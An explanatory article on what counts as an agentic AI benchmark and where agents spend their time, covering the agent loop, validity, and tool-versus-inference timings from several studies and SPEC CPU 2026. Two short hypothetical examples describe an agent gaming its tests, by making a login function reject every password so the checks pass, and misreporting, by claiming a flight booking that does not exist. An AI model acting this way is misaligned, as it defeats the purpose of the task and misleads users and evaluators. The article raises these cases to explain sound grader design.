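# Agentic AI benchmarks: what counts as one, and how much of an agent's workload each covers

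## What makes a test a benchmark of AI agents

An AI agent is a system in which a model chooses actions, carries them out through tools and uses the results to choose the next ones. The model is usually a large language model, a program trained on text that generates text in reply. The tools may be a command line, a web browser or a company's booking database. Developers test agents with benchmarks. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of agentic benchmarks that have appeared since 2024 at more than 200.

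The phrase "agentic benchmark" is now also used for tests of things other than agents. Some measure how well a bank of servers handles requests from agents, and others time processors on the kinds of program that agents call. Readers who see the phrase on a results page therefore have to check what ran to know whether an agent attempted anything.

### What a benchmark fixes

*Benchmarking Basics* (Kounev, 2020) defines a benchmark as a tool, together with a methodology, for evaluating and comparing systems. A benchmark has a workload (the programs that run and the conditions they run under), one or more metrics, and rules for carrying out the measurement from start to finish. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a non-profit that has set standards for computer tests since 1988, wants the workload to be a strictly defined set of operations. When two laboratories run the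 same operations under the same rules, they can attribute differences in their results to differences between their machines.

AI researchers tend to use a looser definition. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark as a standard collection of datasets with scoring metrics. The two definitions are nearly equivalent for a quiz, since every model answers the same questions. They differ for agents because a benchmark can fix the task and the final check, but the agent decides the operations in between. One agent may need five steps where another takes fifty.

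The system under test also includes more than the model. It covers everything whose change could change the score, including the harness, the software that supplies the model with prompts and tools and runs the loop. According to Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, anyone who evaluates an agent is evaluating the harness and model together. Shi and colleagues estimated the contribution of each by running eight models, each under two harnesses, on 54 benchmarks. After adjusting for benchmark difficulty, they found a gap of 0.451 between the best and worst models, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a gap of 0.087 between the best and worst harnesses. The model matters far more, but a difference of 0.087 would still reorder a close ranking, so readers need to know which harness was used as well as which model.

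### One run of the agent loop

In an example task from Anthropic, an agent has to fix a login function that lets people in when the password field is empty. One test checks that the function rejects an empty password, and another checks that it rejects a null (missing) value. Both tests fail at the start.

The steps below are an invented but ordinary example. The mechanics follow *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an OpenAI engineer's account of the company's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt containing general instructions, a list of the available tools, the agent's folder write permissions and network access, the current directory, and the user's request. It sends this prompt to the model for inference, in which the server converts the text into tokens (numbered fragments of text) and the model generates new tokens in response. The output is either a closing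 message or a request for a tool call, in this case to run the two tests.

The harness runs the two tests in a sandbox, an isolated environment with set limits on files, network, memory and time. Both fail. The harness appends the error messages to the prompt and calls the model again, and the model outputs a request to read the login file. On the third call it outputs an edit that makes the code reject empty passwords, and on the fourth a request to rerun the tests. The empty-password test now passes, but the null test still fails because this programming language treats a missing value differently from an empty string. The harness adds that result to the prompt. The fifth call produces a second edit, and the sixth produces another test run, in which both tests pass. On the seventh call, the model outputs a message that the bug is fixed. The loop stops because there is no further tool call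 to carry out.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write the same cycle in three short equations. In slightly simplified notation, with $h_t$ for the history so far, $a_t$ for the action, $o_t$ for the observation that comes back, $\pi$ for the agent's way of choosing and $E$ for the environment:

$$a_t = \pi(h_t), \qquad o_t = E(a_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = h_t \oplus (a_t, o_t)$$

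The last equation appends the newest action and its result to the history. In the login example, the agent took the fifth action only because of the fourth observation. If both tests had passed at that point, the agent would have stopped two steps earlier.

Appending adds work because every new prompt contains the whole of the previous one, and Bolin notes that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it hands control back to the user. Servers can save work by reusing their earlier computation on the unchanged part of the prompt. When the history approaches the model's maximum length, the harness replaces it with a shorter version. None of this happens when a model answers single questions, which is a large part of why agent traffic is worth testing separately.

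A grader then turns the run into a score. The grader can be a test, a rule, a model or a person. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript, the record of everything the agent did and wrote, from the outcome, the state of the environment afterwards. For example, an agent may say it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. The obvious way to grade the login task is to run the two tests on the edited code, but a benchmark could also check that the system logged the blocked attempt, or have a second model judge the quality of the code.

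The workload of an agent under test consists of model inference, tool use, the sandbox, feeding results into the next prompt, and grading. Of these, only grading belongs to the benchmark. An agent at work in a company may have no equivalent, or a person may review its results.

### The dispute over "agentic"

"Agent" has no settled definition, and different definitions would count different tests as agent benchmarks. Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?*, report that an October 2025 workshop of more than 40 specialists, held partly to work towards a shared definition, found no consensus. Some definitions make tool use the defining feature, so a model that calls a calculator once would count as an agent. Others keep to an older formula, in which an agent perceives, plans and acts. Still others require continual learning, which would exclude a coding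 agent whose model stays the same from one job to the next.

Some public bodies use "agentic AI" in another sense, to mean several coordinated agents. Darous (2026), in *Agentic AI*, a survey of definitions for the French data protection authority, quotes the European Data Protection Supervisor's view that an agent is a single system, while agentic AI coordinates several. The OECD, in *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, also generally reserves the term for multiple coordinated agents. By this definition, a single agent repairing a login function is not agentic AI, although the benchmarks that researchers call agentic are full of such tasks.

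Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agents That Matter*, treat "agentic" as a matter of degree. They point out that a thermostat would qualify as an agent under the traditional definition, an entity that perceives and acts on its environment. From existing definitions, they gather the factors that make a system more agentic: a more complex environment, goals that nobody has broken down for it, less supervision, the use of tools or planning, and steps determined by the model's output. Tabassi and colleagues also favour a spectrum, arguing that what a system is called does not change what it can do.

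This seems right for describing systems but is less helpful for tests. Benchmarks can be more or less demanding, but readers of a score need to know whether the model's actions had consequences during the run. That question has a yes-or-no answer, which does not depend on agreeing what an agent is.

### Three tests under one name

Tests now marketed as agentic fall into three kinds. In a task benchmark, a live agent attempts tasks, and a grader scores the outcome or the agent's behavior. A serving benchmark measures the speed, scale and cost at which a system serves agents' model calls. A component proxy is an ordinary program or test that represents one part of an agent's workload, such as the work a processor does when an agent compiles code.

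| Kind of test | What runs | Question | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task benchmark | A live agent with tools, a sandbox and a grader | Can the agent do the job, and do it properly? | Success rate |
| Serving benchmark | A model on servers, under traffic shaped like that of agents | How many agents can this installation serve, how quickly and at what price? | Waiting time, tokens per second, cost per million tokens |
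| Component proxy | An ordinary program, with no agent | How fast does this part run? | Running time, or operations per second |

SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference*, a guide from a firm that publishes a serving benchmark, distinguishes task tests from serving tests and advises readers to keep their scores separate. The advice is sound because a high score on one kind of test doesn't imply a high score on the other. For example, the server that generates the most tokens per second can be running a model that solves no tasks.

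Component proxies have the longest history of the three. The best test of a computer is the user's own application, but as Kounev explains, moving that application to every candidate machine is usually too much work, and sometimes the application does not exist yet. Engineers therefore use substitutes. A microbenchmark tests one part of a system by itself, such as the unit that does decimal arithmetic. A kernel benchmark runs the section of code where an application spends much of its time. Engineers hope to use these small programs to predict something about the large one, but a known weakness is that they may leave out the operating system or use memory unrealistically. A component proxy for an agent can also leave out the model that decides which programs run.

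### A working test

A benchmark of agent behaviour must run a live model whose later choices depend on the results of its earlier actions. Checking what each test ran against this rule clears up most of the confusion over which tests count as agent benchmarks.

The nearest published equivalent comes from Kim and colleagues, who extend a checklist by Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. An agentic benchmark, in their account, has tasks in which later actions depend on earlier observations, important information stays hidden until the agent looks for it, and the agent has to revise its approach as evidence comes in. They also give a formal condition, which a simpler notation can express. A task is agentic if

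$$1 - \frac{V_{\text{single}}}{V_{\text{loop}}} > \delta$$

Here $V_{\text{loop}}$ is the average success of the best possible policy, or way of choosing actions, that can interact with the environment, and $V_{\text{single}}$ is the average success of the best system that answers from the task description in a single pass. The left-hand side is the share of achievable success lost without interaction. If the best interactive system solves 80% of tasks and the best single-pass system solves 20%, that share is 0.75. If the single-pass system solves 76%, the share is 0.05, and the environment was hardly needed. The threshold $\delta$ varies with the task. Nobody can compute the best possible policy, so in practice the comparison has to use the best available systems.

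The classification therefore changes with the technology, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. School mathematics problems would become agentic for a model that needed a calculator, and software repairs that now take many steps may one day need only one. Their formula classifies tasks, whereas the working test classifies runs, so the two can give different results. Shi and colleagues made ordinary question sets agentic, including an exam called HLE, by letting agents use tools and write files. A model that searches, reads and then changes its answer is acting as an agent, but one that answers from memory on the first call is just taking the original exam. A benchmark made up mostly of questions answered from memory would provide a live loop but reveal little about how well agents use it.

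**A single function-calling question** gives the model a request and a list of functions and requires it to write the correct call. The grader compares the call with a reference answer. No program executes the call, so the model never receives a result and the question fails the working test. *System1-Arena* (2026) includes questions of this type, which take a fixed state from a recorded session or a game and score one decision "without continuing the interaction", but keeps them separate from its 138 live environments. *AgentVQA* (2026) defines agentic tasks more broadly, to include the perception and reasoning that interaction requires, and so presents 1,000 multiple-choice questions about screenshots, robots, games and other subjects as an agentic benchmark.

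Such questions are cheap to run and easy to reproduce, and a model that cannot pick the right function will do poorly as an agent. But it is hard to infer from single decisions how well a model will do on whole jobs. A model that makes the right choice 95% of the time would finish a 20-step job about 36% of the time if its errors were independent and could not be undone. Real agents often notice and repair their errors, as in the login example, but they also make errors that cause more errors. Single questions don't measure either tendency.

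**A replayed session** is harder to classify because it may well involve a live model. In AgentX, the serving benchmark from SemiAnalysis, a real model on real hardware processes requests that copy the lengths and timing of recorded coding sessions, with synthetic text in place of the originals. The model generates tokens, but the recording has already determined what comes next. AgentX therefore does not test agent behaviour, and SemiAnalysis does not claim that it does. A replay that kept the original text and let the model choose what to do at every step would still not be such a test, because each step would start from the state the recorded agent had reached, so the model would never face the consequences of its own mistakes.

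In a **processor test**, a chip compiles a program or searches a database, and no model takes part. The test involves no decisions by an agent, even if agents often run the same program and the test copies its command from an agent's log. It is a component proxy, and its score is evidence about the speed of that component.

### Feedback of content and feedback of timing

The replay case depends on the difference between two kinds of feedback. With content feedback, a result changes the agent's next choice. For example, the agent edits a function again because the null test failed. With timing feedback, the system's speed affects when the next request arrives but not what it contains.

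When an agent waits for each reply before continuing, a faster server receives more requests. Suppose the agent spends five seconds running a tool between each reply and its next request. A server that takes 20 seconds to reply will receive 144 requests from this agent in an hour, while one that takes 10 seconds will receive 240. A test that sent requests on a fixed schedule would miss this effect. AgentX reproduces it by holding back each request until the earlier ones it depends on have finished. As SemiAnalysis puts it, "Faster servers advance through a session sooner". People in the field call this a closed loop. The term is accurate but easy to misread as meaning that an agent is making decisions inside the loop.

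A server test that replays agent sessions without feeding back the content of new responses also reflects only the recorded model's behavior. The amount of work an agent generates depends on how well it interprets its results. Shi and colleagues found that, on the easiest tasks in their collection, three leading models used only 42% as many tokens as five weaker ones. Inspection of the runs suggested that the weaker models misunderstood instructions and repeated tool calls. If an operator installs a better model, the real traffic may therefore shrink while the replayed traffic, including any unnecessary calls, stays the same.

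The two kinds of feedback can also merge. In one *System1-Arena* setting, the environment keeps running while the model computes, for as long as that model typically takes to respond, and continues the previous action in the meantime. A slow model therefore faces different decisions from a fast one. In most office and coding tasks, delays matter less, at least until a time limit runs out.

### Coverage and construct validity

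Few tests reproduce everything an agent does, and a partial test can be perfectly useful. Two ideas help in judging one.

Coverage is the share of a stated workload that a test reproduces. It can be measured by the parts of the workload, its running time, or the kinds of task in it. These measures may give very different figures, so a coverage figure means little unless its author says which one was used. A benchmark made up of login repairs exercises every part of the agent's loop but only one kind of task. A compiler test reproduces only one part of the loop, though that part might account for a large share of the running time.

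Coverage of running time has an exact consequence, known as Amdahl's law. If a component accounts for a fraction $p$ of the total time and becomes $q$ times faster, then, as Kounev derives, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{1 - p\left(1 - \frac{1}{q}\right)}$$

Suppose tool programs take 40% of an agent's time. A processor that runs them twice as fast makes the whole job 1.25 times faster, and even an infinitely fast one would make it only 1.67 times faster. If a vendor reports the doubling but omits the 40%, the figure is true, but the buyer can conclude very little from it about the speed of the whole job.

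Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures what it is said to measure, so it depends on the claim as much as on the test. A compiler benchmark may be an excellent measure of how fast a chip compiles code but a poor measure of how fast an agent finishes its work. Low coverage is a common reason for low validity. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, gives the example of a benchmark said to measure "agentic tool use" that samples only the behaviour a program can easily score, such as whether calls succeed.

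A benchmark that covers the full loop can still be invalid. In the login task, even with a live model, real tools, a sandbox and feedback at every step, an agent could rewrite the function so that it refused every password. Both tests would pass and the grader would record a success, although no user could log in. A third test, checking that the correct password opens the account, would catch this.

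## Where agents spend their time: the Georgia Tech and Intel measurements

To know what share of an agent's running time a test covers, we first have to measure where the time goes. One widely quoted measurement comes from *A CPU-Centric Perspective on Agentic AI* (Raj, Wang and Krishna, 2025). Raj and Krishna are at Georgia Tech, and Wang is at Intel, which sells CPUs, the general-purpose processors that run most tools. The model usually runs on a GPU, a processor that does many calculations in parallel. In the first version of the paper, tools took up to 90.6% of latency, the time between a request and its answer. Vendors have repeated the figure without its conditions. Red Hat, for example, gives a range of 50–90% for "agentic workloads" in general.

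The 90.6% comes from a program that searches a large document collection once and then answers a question. In most of the laboratory tests of agents that work in a loop, inference took more time than tools did.

### Five workloads, sorted three ways

Raj and colleagues classify systems by whether the orchestrator is the model or an ordinary program, whether the path is fixed in advance or chosen in response to intermediate results, and whether the system goes through its tools once or many times. They then pick five systems that differ in these three properties.

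| Workload | Orchestrator | Path | Steps | Tool timed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haystack | Program | Fixed | One | Search of a document collection |
| LangChain | Program | Fixed | One | Web search and summarizing |
| Toolformer | Model | Variable | One | WolframAlpha, an online calculator |
| ChemCrow | Model | Variable | Many | Search for chemistry papers |
| SWE-Agent | Model | Variable | Many | Python and shell commands |

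Haystack and LangChain are toolkits, and the researchers built one question-answering pipeline with each. Neither pipeline passes the working test for agent behaviour, because the model doesn't choose the steps. The LangChain pipeline, for example, always searches the web, shortens what it finds and passes the result to the model. Toolformer is a borderline case, since its model decides to call the calculator and uses the result but takes no further action. Only ChemCrow and SWE-Agent clearly run an agent loop. Many companies use fixed pipelines, so timing them is worthwhile, but the timings are weak evidence about agents.

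For the first version, the team used a server with a 48-core Intel CPU and an Nvidia B200, which was a state-of-the-art GPU at the time. Most of the models were small. Toolformer ran on GPT-J, a 2021 model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). LangChain ran on a model with 20 billion parameters, and SWE-Agent on one with 32 billion. ChemCrow called GPT-4 over the internet.

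### Where the 90.6% comes from

The Haystack pipeline represents each text as a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. The CPU compares each question's list with every entry in the index and passes the five closest passages to the model, which writes the answer. The collection was 305 gigabytes of web text, far more than the GPU's memory could hold. Searching it took 6.0 to 8.0 seconds, depending on the set of questions, and inference took at most half a second. The search accounted for 84.5% to 90.6% of the total time.

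Raj and colleagues chose the exact search method because an earlier study had found that it led to more accurate answers. The choice was reasonable, but it contributed to the headline figure, since an approximate search skips most of the comparisons and would have been quicker.

The other workloads in the first version gave lower shares. SWE-Agent's commands took 43.8%, 64.7% and 78.7% of the time on three sets of programming problems. In the LangChain pipeline, web search and summarizing could together take more than half of the time. ChemCrow's literature search took 4.0 to 10.1 seconds in runs that lasted 12.6 to 18.8 seconds, so for at least one question it took less than a third of the run.

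The current version, retitled *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution*, has two more authors and uses two test systems and a smaller document collection (115 gigabytes). Its headline figure is now "up to 88%" instead of 90.6%, though the body gives up to 89% for document search. Toolformer is at the low end. Inference took 88% of its time on one system and 77% on the other, which had a faster GPU, leaving at most 12% and 23% for the calculator. SWE-Agent's tools took 25–38% on the slower system and up to 65% on the faster one. A one-line summary of the study should therefore give a range of roughly 12% to 89%, with the caveat that it depends on the workload and the GPU.

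The paper's phrase "tool processing on CPUs" can also mislead, because some of this time is spent waiting for other people's computers. WolframAlpha does its calculations on its own servers, and ChemCrow has to download papers. The researchers leave both workloads out of a later experiment on CPU scheduling because so much of the processing is external.

In *Not All AI Agents Are Equal*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) measured the time agents spent running local tools separately from the time they spent waiting for web services. They ran the agents on a cloud server with Google's Gemini 3 Flash as the model. In document search, local tools took 62% of the time. In web search, waiting for web services took 49% and local tools only 10.5%. A faster CPU would therefore barely speed up the web-search agent, even though tools would appear to take most of its time if both kinds were counted together.

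### Agents that run in a loop

Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, timed the kind of agent that the public now uses. In May 2026 they ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, with two open models, Gemma 4 (31 billion parameters) and Qwen3.6 (27 billion), on two Nvidia H100 GPUs. They tested each model with and without "thinking", the extra text a model generates to reason before it acts. The tasks came from five benchmarks covering data analysis, general assistance, software engineering and command-line work. A program between the agent and the model server logged every request so that the team could match the server's timings to the agent's steps.

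Inference took 71–98% of the agents' time, and tools took the remaining 2–29%. Tool shares were lowest on DABStep, a set of data-analysis tasks, where inference took at least 96% of the time. The highest tool share, 28.7%, was on GAIA, a set of general-assistant questions that agents use the web to answer. On the software-engineering and command-line benchmarks, tools took at most about 18%.

Even these figures count some inference as tool time. Claude Code can delegate part of a job to a second agent, and Yuan and colleagues count that agent's entire run as a tool call. With Gemma's thinking enabled on GAIA, 51 such calls averaged 322 seconds and took about 4.6 hours in total, while fetching web pages took about 15 hours. Counting the delegated model calls as inference would lower the tool share further.

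Souvik Kundu of Intel, who co-wrote this study, also joined the later version of the CPU-centric paper as an author. The two sets of results do not contradict each other, because one covers mostly short jobs with small models and heavy tools, while the other covers long jobs in which the agent calls a mid-sized model dozens of times.

A different Georgia Tech group, the Systems for AI Lab, asked OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, to build a web application. *Agentic Workloads for Inference Evaluation* reports that three messages from the user in that session led to 130 requests to the model. Almost 80% of the waits between requests were shorter than 100 milliseconds, but 6% were longer than 10 seconds.

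Each wait runs from the end of one model reply to the sending of the next request, so it can include a delay in the harness or a person typing as well as tool time. The lab capped inference at about 15 minutes in total. About eight of the waits exceeded 10 seconds, which adds at least 80 seconds, but the percentages don't set an upper limit on the total wait. An average wait would describe the session poorly, because most waits were negligible and a few were long.

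The lab also found that consecutive requests can share 90–99% of their text. It then ran similar artificial sessions on an H100. When the server reused its earlier computation, the typical delay before the first output grew from about 60 milliseconds to 0.33 seconds over a session. Without this reuse, the delay reached about 10 seconds by the time the prompt was 100,000 tokens long. Whether the same agent with the same tools appears to spend most of its time on inference could therefore depend on one server setting.

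### Why the shares move

A tool share depends on inference time as much as on tool time. If the old share is $s$ and inference becomes $k$ times faster while the tools take as long as before, the new share is

$$s' = \frac{s}{s + (1-s)/k}$$

If tools take 38% of an agent's time and inference becomes three times faster, the tools' share rises to 65%. These two percentages happen to match the highest SWE-Agent figures on the two systems that Raj and colleagues used. A faster accelerator therefore raises the tool share even though no tool has slowed down, so a high share may mean that the tools are slow or that the GPU is very fast.

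**Model size** usually works in the opposite direction, because a larger model does more calculation for each token and so takes longer to reply on the same hardware. Long inference time can also come from an agent repeatedly getting the same step wrong, since each failure sends it back to the model. On ADE-Bench, a set of data-analysis tasks, Yuan and colleagues found that Gemma without thinking made 2,757 attempts to edit files, of which 95.4% failed. The attempts took about 0.07 seconds each, or little more than three minutes of tool time in total, but the agent averaged 109 turns per task, against 18 with thinking switched on.

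Which tool an agent uses can matter most, and a label such as "coding" does little to identify it. *JS$^2$* (2026) includes timings for MBPP, a set of short Python problems where running the code takes almost no time. *AgentCgroup* (2026) covers coding jobs that take 5 to 11 minutes each, and it counts the time needed to start the sandbox and the agent. Across five studies, tools' share of the time in coding tasks ranges from almost nothing to about two thirds.

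| Study | Coding workload | Share of time in tools |
|---|---|---|
| *JS$^2$* | Short Python problems | At most 0.13% |
| *AgentCgroup* | Longer coding jobs | 13–24%, plus 31–48% for start-up |
| Yuan and colleagues | SWE-bench Pro, repairs to real software | Up to 17.7% |
| Choi and colleagues | Average of three benchmarks, from short problems to repairs | 39% |
| Raj and colleagues, current version | SWE-Agent on programming problems | 25–38%, or up to 65% with a faster GPU |

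The start-up row shows how much the model's share of the time depends on what researchers count. In *AgentCgroup*, the model takes 40–45% of a job's total time, but most of the remaining time once start-up is excluded. The test setup can also determine part of the result. In *SPORK* (2026), tools take 16% of the time on τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, but the experiment sets a simulated minimum of two seconds for the database calls. The same paper reports 19% for GAIA and 37% for BrowseComp, a web-research benchmark, where the tools contact real web services.

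**Batch size**, the number of requests that a system processes together, changes the balance between CPU and GPU because they slow down at different points. The CPU in the first Raj experiments could run 96 threads (streams of instructions) at once. When the LangChain batch grew from 64 requests to 128, the processes had to take turns, and summarizing a request's documents on the CPU went from 2.9 to 6.3 seconds. Inference also slowed, from 2.6 to 3.9 seconds. The CPU's share of the time spent on these two stages rose from 53% to 62%. On another machine, the CPU's share of energy use, excluding idle power, rose from 20% for a single request to 44% for a batch of 128.

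More **concurrent agents** can also increase the share of time spent on inference. Yuan and colleagues raised the number of agents running on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a command-line benchmark, from 15 to 20. The GPUs no longer had room to keep every agent's history, and the share of input that the server could reuse fell from 99% to 17%. The speed of each request fell from 30 tokens per second to 17, and to 10 with 25 agents. The team took its main measurements at traffic low enough to avoid this, so a busier installation with the same agents would probably spend an even larger share of its time on inference. *JS$^2$* describes a related effect, in which requests on a busy server come to spend more time queueing than generating text.

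Faster inference can leave agents queuing for the CPU. Choi and colleagues replayed recorded agent sessions with longer and shorter model delays, and found that with shorter delays, more agents ran their tools at the same time and competed for the CPU. Adding agents can raise or lower the share of time spent on tools, depending on which resource runs short first. Testing one agent at a time cannot show which resource that is.

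### From test workloads to production

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring everyday use. It collected logs of about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex for their own work. Between a user's request and the agent's final reply, tools took 59.8% of the total time and the model took 41.0% (the two can overlap). Yuan's team found the reverse with the same harness.

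Tool time is distributed very unevenly, which the totals don't show. In the median request, tools took 0.3 seconds and the model 28.8 seconds. Only 4% of tool calls lasted more than a minute, but they made up 85% of all tool time. The totals are useful for planning a whole company's machines, but the medians are a better guide to making the typical reply feel quicker, which depends mostly on inference. Benchmarks with short, self-contained tasks may leave out the rare long commands, which is one plausible reason their tool shares are lower.

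Some of the tool time in these logs is not processor work either. For most Codex tool calls, Zhu and colleagues could compare the full length of the call with the time its commands spent running. These calls lasted 418 hours in total, of which about 78 fell outside the commands, and the team suspects that some of this was spent waiting for permission to run them. Claude Code also has a tool that asks the user a question, and the wait for an answer counts as tool time. Over whole sessions, people account for 92.3% of the elapsed time, mostly because they leave sessions open while they do something else.

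These are real sessions, but the developers recorded their own use, much of it in research on computer systems. They may well run longer experiments than most programmers do, and their logs include no customer service or office work.

Commercial operators have better data but seldom release it. For *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems*, Park, Kondrashov and colleagues (2026) obtained an eight-hour record from a cluster run by the Chinese company Ant Group, with usage data from 100 sandboxes. The sandboxes sat idle most of the time and worked in short bursts. The timing of individual steps was too sensitive to collect, so the team used public benchmarks to measure how time was divided between the model and tools, running 20 tasks from each on a single H100. In those runs, tools took 13–48% of the time and the harness took up to 9%.

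The top figure, 48%, came from an agent called Hermes on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Yuan and colleagues had found at most 17.6% on the same benchmark with Claude Code. The model in the Park study uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token, so it probably replies faster, but the harness and task selection also differed. One team's share therefore does not carry over to another team's set-up, even on the same benchmark.

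Measurements of a handful of open workloads can show that tool time is sometimes large enough to matter, and the case for measuring it is strong. They can also show the effect of changing one thing while the rest stays fixed, as with the faster GPU. They cannot give a typical share of tool time for agents in production, because the researchers chose their workloads for variety or convenience, not as a sample of real traffic, and nobody has published the mix of jobs needed to weight them into an average. Several of the models in the most quoted study were also already old or small when it came out.

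Converting these shares into the number of CPUs that a data center needs is even harder. An agent that waits ten seconds for a web page adds ten seconds to its tool time but uses almost no CPU, and the same processor can serve other agents in the meantime. To estimate how many CPUs to install, an operator needs to know how busy the processors are under a realistic number of agents, which Choi and colleagues measured for three kinds of task.

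Operators can measure how their own agents spend their time rather than rely on published figures. Claude Code and Codex both keep a timestamped log of every session by default, and Zhu and colleagues have released the programs they used to compute timings from such logs.

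## SPEC CPU 2026: what a general computing benchmark measures

Buyers have used SPEC CPU to compare processors for more than three decades. It is a collection of ordinary programs that SPEC distributes with fixed inputs and rules. The 2026 version, released in May, is the first major update since 2017. SPEC CPU fails the working test for an agent benchmark because no model chooses what happens next in its programs. But it includes compilers and other software that agents run as tools, so it may still be useful as a component proxy for an operator who knows how long agents spend running local tools and wants to know how much a faster processor would help.

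Some of the companies behind SPEC CPU 2026 already connect it with agents. In a statement published by SPEC, John Hu of the server maker IEIT Systems introduces the suite by citing the growth of agentic AI, in which CPUs schedule tasks and manage workflows.

### How a score is made

SPEC CPU 2026 contains 52 benchmarks in four suites. The two integer suites hold general software such as compilers and databases, and the two floating-point suites hold mostly scientific simulations. Each type has a speed version, which measures how quickly a machine finishes one job, and a rate version, which measures how much work it completes when running many copies of a program at once. Testers compile and run the supplied source code, and SPEC's tools check the output against expected answers.

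If the reference machine takes time $R_i$ on program $i$ and the tested machine takes $T_i$, the speed ratio is $R_i/T_i$. If the tested machine instead finishes $c$ copies in time $T_i$, the rate ratio is $cR_i/T_i$. In examples from SPEC, a program that plays the board game Othello takes 37,556 seconds on the reference machine and 2,956 seconds on a newer one, for a speed ratio of 12.70. In the rate version, the reference machine runs one copy in 638 seconds, so a machine that finishes four copies in 295 seconds gets a ratio of 8.65.

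The suite's overall score is the geometric mean of its $n$ ratios. When two machines A and B are compared on speed, the reference times cancel out:

$$\frac{G_A}{G_B} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{T_{B,i}}{T_{A,i}}\right)^{1/n}$$

The choice of reference machine, an old Lenovo server, therefore does not affect how two newer machines compare. Every program counts equally in the overall score. In the integer rate suite, which has 14 programs, doubling the speed of any one of them raises the score by about 5%, whether it is the Python interpreter or the Othello player. An agent that spends most of its tool time in Python would benefit far more from a faster interpreter than from a faster Othello player, so the ratios for individual programs are more informative here than the overall score.

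SPEC treats a published result as both an observation and a declaration that others can obtain the same performance. Testers must disclose every condition that affects performance and use parts that customers can buy. They run each program three times and report the median, or twice and report the slower run. The rules ban optimizations that help only the benchmark. A vendor can clear a disputed optimization by showing that it speeds up independently written, real-world code by more than 1.75%. No independent auditor checks the results, so the system relies on honest testers, on others being able to repeat the results, and on peer review of those published on SPEC's website.

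Companies may also publish estimated performance scores if they label them clearly. Chips take years to design, and designers need to predict scores long before they have one to test. SPEC does not allow estimates of energy use, because manufacturing differences make power consumption too hard to predict.

### What happens when the whole chip is busy

In *Performance Characterization of SPEC CPU 2026 on AMD EPYC 9755 Processor*, AMD engineers Kashyap, Ramanathan and Bhattacharya (2026) studied the new suite on a server with two of these processors. They compiled everything with the same version of GCC, an open-source compiler, and ran each rate program first as a single copy and then as 512 copies, one per hardware thread. Each core can send up to eight operations for execution per clock cycle, and the engineers measured how many of these slots led to useful work and why the rest did not.

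They identified three clusters of programs:

- **Programs with many branches**, the points where a program chooses which instructions to run next. This cluster includes the Python interpreter and cppcheck, which looks for bugs in source code. More than a quarter of cppcheck's instructions are branches. The processor predicts over 99% of them correctly, but making so many predictions is itself a bottleneck.
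- **Programs that keep the core busy**, such as encrypted database queries and a brain simulator.
- **Programs that wait for memory**, mostly simulations of physical systems such as oceans and the atmosphere.

The two compilers and the database, which matter most to coding agents after Python, are not in any of the three.

With 512 copies, two copies share each core. On average, a copy could not use 19.3% of its slots because it was the other copy's turn. The core can do useful work for the other copy in those slots, so the figure is better read as how much the copies slow each other down than as a loss of throughput, which is how Kashyap and colleagues describe it.

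Marian, a translation program, slowed down more. It used 43.0% of its slots for useful work when running alone, but only 13.2% with 512 copies running. Each group of eight cores shares a 32-megabyte cache (a small, fast memory), and the copies kept pushing each other's data out of it. An ocean model slowed down because the server ran out of memory bandwidth. The share of its slots lost to waiting for memory rose from 45% to 90%.

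A server running tools for many agents could face the same kinds of competition, so single-copy scores are a poor guide to its capacity. But 512 copies of one program also differ from a group of agents, which run different tools in short bursts. In the 2026 suite's experimental Rolling Round-Robin mode, every core runs all the programs in the same order but starts at a different point. The suite's developers mention data centers that run AI agents as one reason for adding this mode (Madhav, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *SPEC CPU*).

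The new mode is more varied but may still understate how much programs slow each other down. Li, Jacob and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin found in *SPEC CPU2026* (2026) that mixing programs this way gave results close to the average of their separate results. They then ran pairs of programs at the same time on separate halves of a 48-core processor. A physics simulation that used a lot of memory slowed the LLVM compiler by 17% while losing at most 6% of its own speed. One agent's heavy job could slow another's in the same way.

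### Which parts of an agent's workload it covers

| Part of the workload | Covered by SPEC CPU 2026? |
|---|---|
| Compiling code | Yes, with GCC and LLVM |
| Running Python | Yes, with the standard interpreter |
| Querying a database | Yes, with SQLite |
| Processing text | Partly: cppcheck matches patterns in source code, but no program searches folders or reads web pages |
| Model calls | No large language model |
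| Starting a sandbox | No |
| Waiting for the network | No |
| Choosing a step from the last result | No |
| Completing the user's task | No, only a check that each program's output is correct |

The compiler benchmarks in the speed suite are the closest match to an agent's work, because they launch thousands of separate commands, as a programmer does when building a large project. On AMD's server, the GCC version ran 178 times faster with 512 threads than with one. Several other integer programs, including a chip-layout tool, gained nothing from the extra threads. An agent that runs one such program at a time would benefit from a faster core but not from more cores.

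Even for the tools it includes, SPEC CPU covers only part of what happens when an agent uses them. Madhav and colleagues wanted at least 95% of the running time to be in the program's own code, so they cut back on file access and operating system calls, which are a large part of listing a folder or installing a package. They also left containers and virtual machines to other SPEC tests, although start-up took much of the time in the *AgentCgroup* coding jobs.

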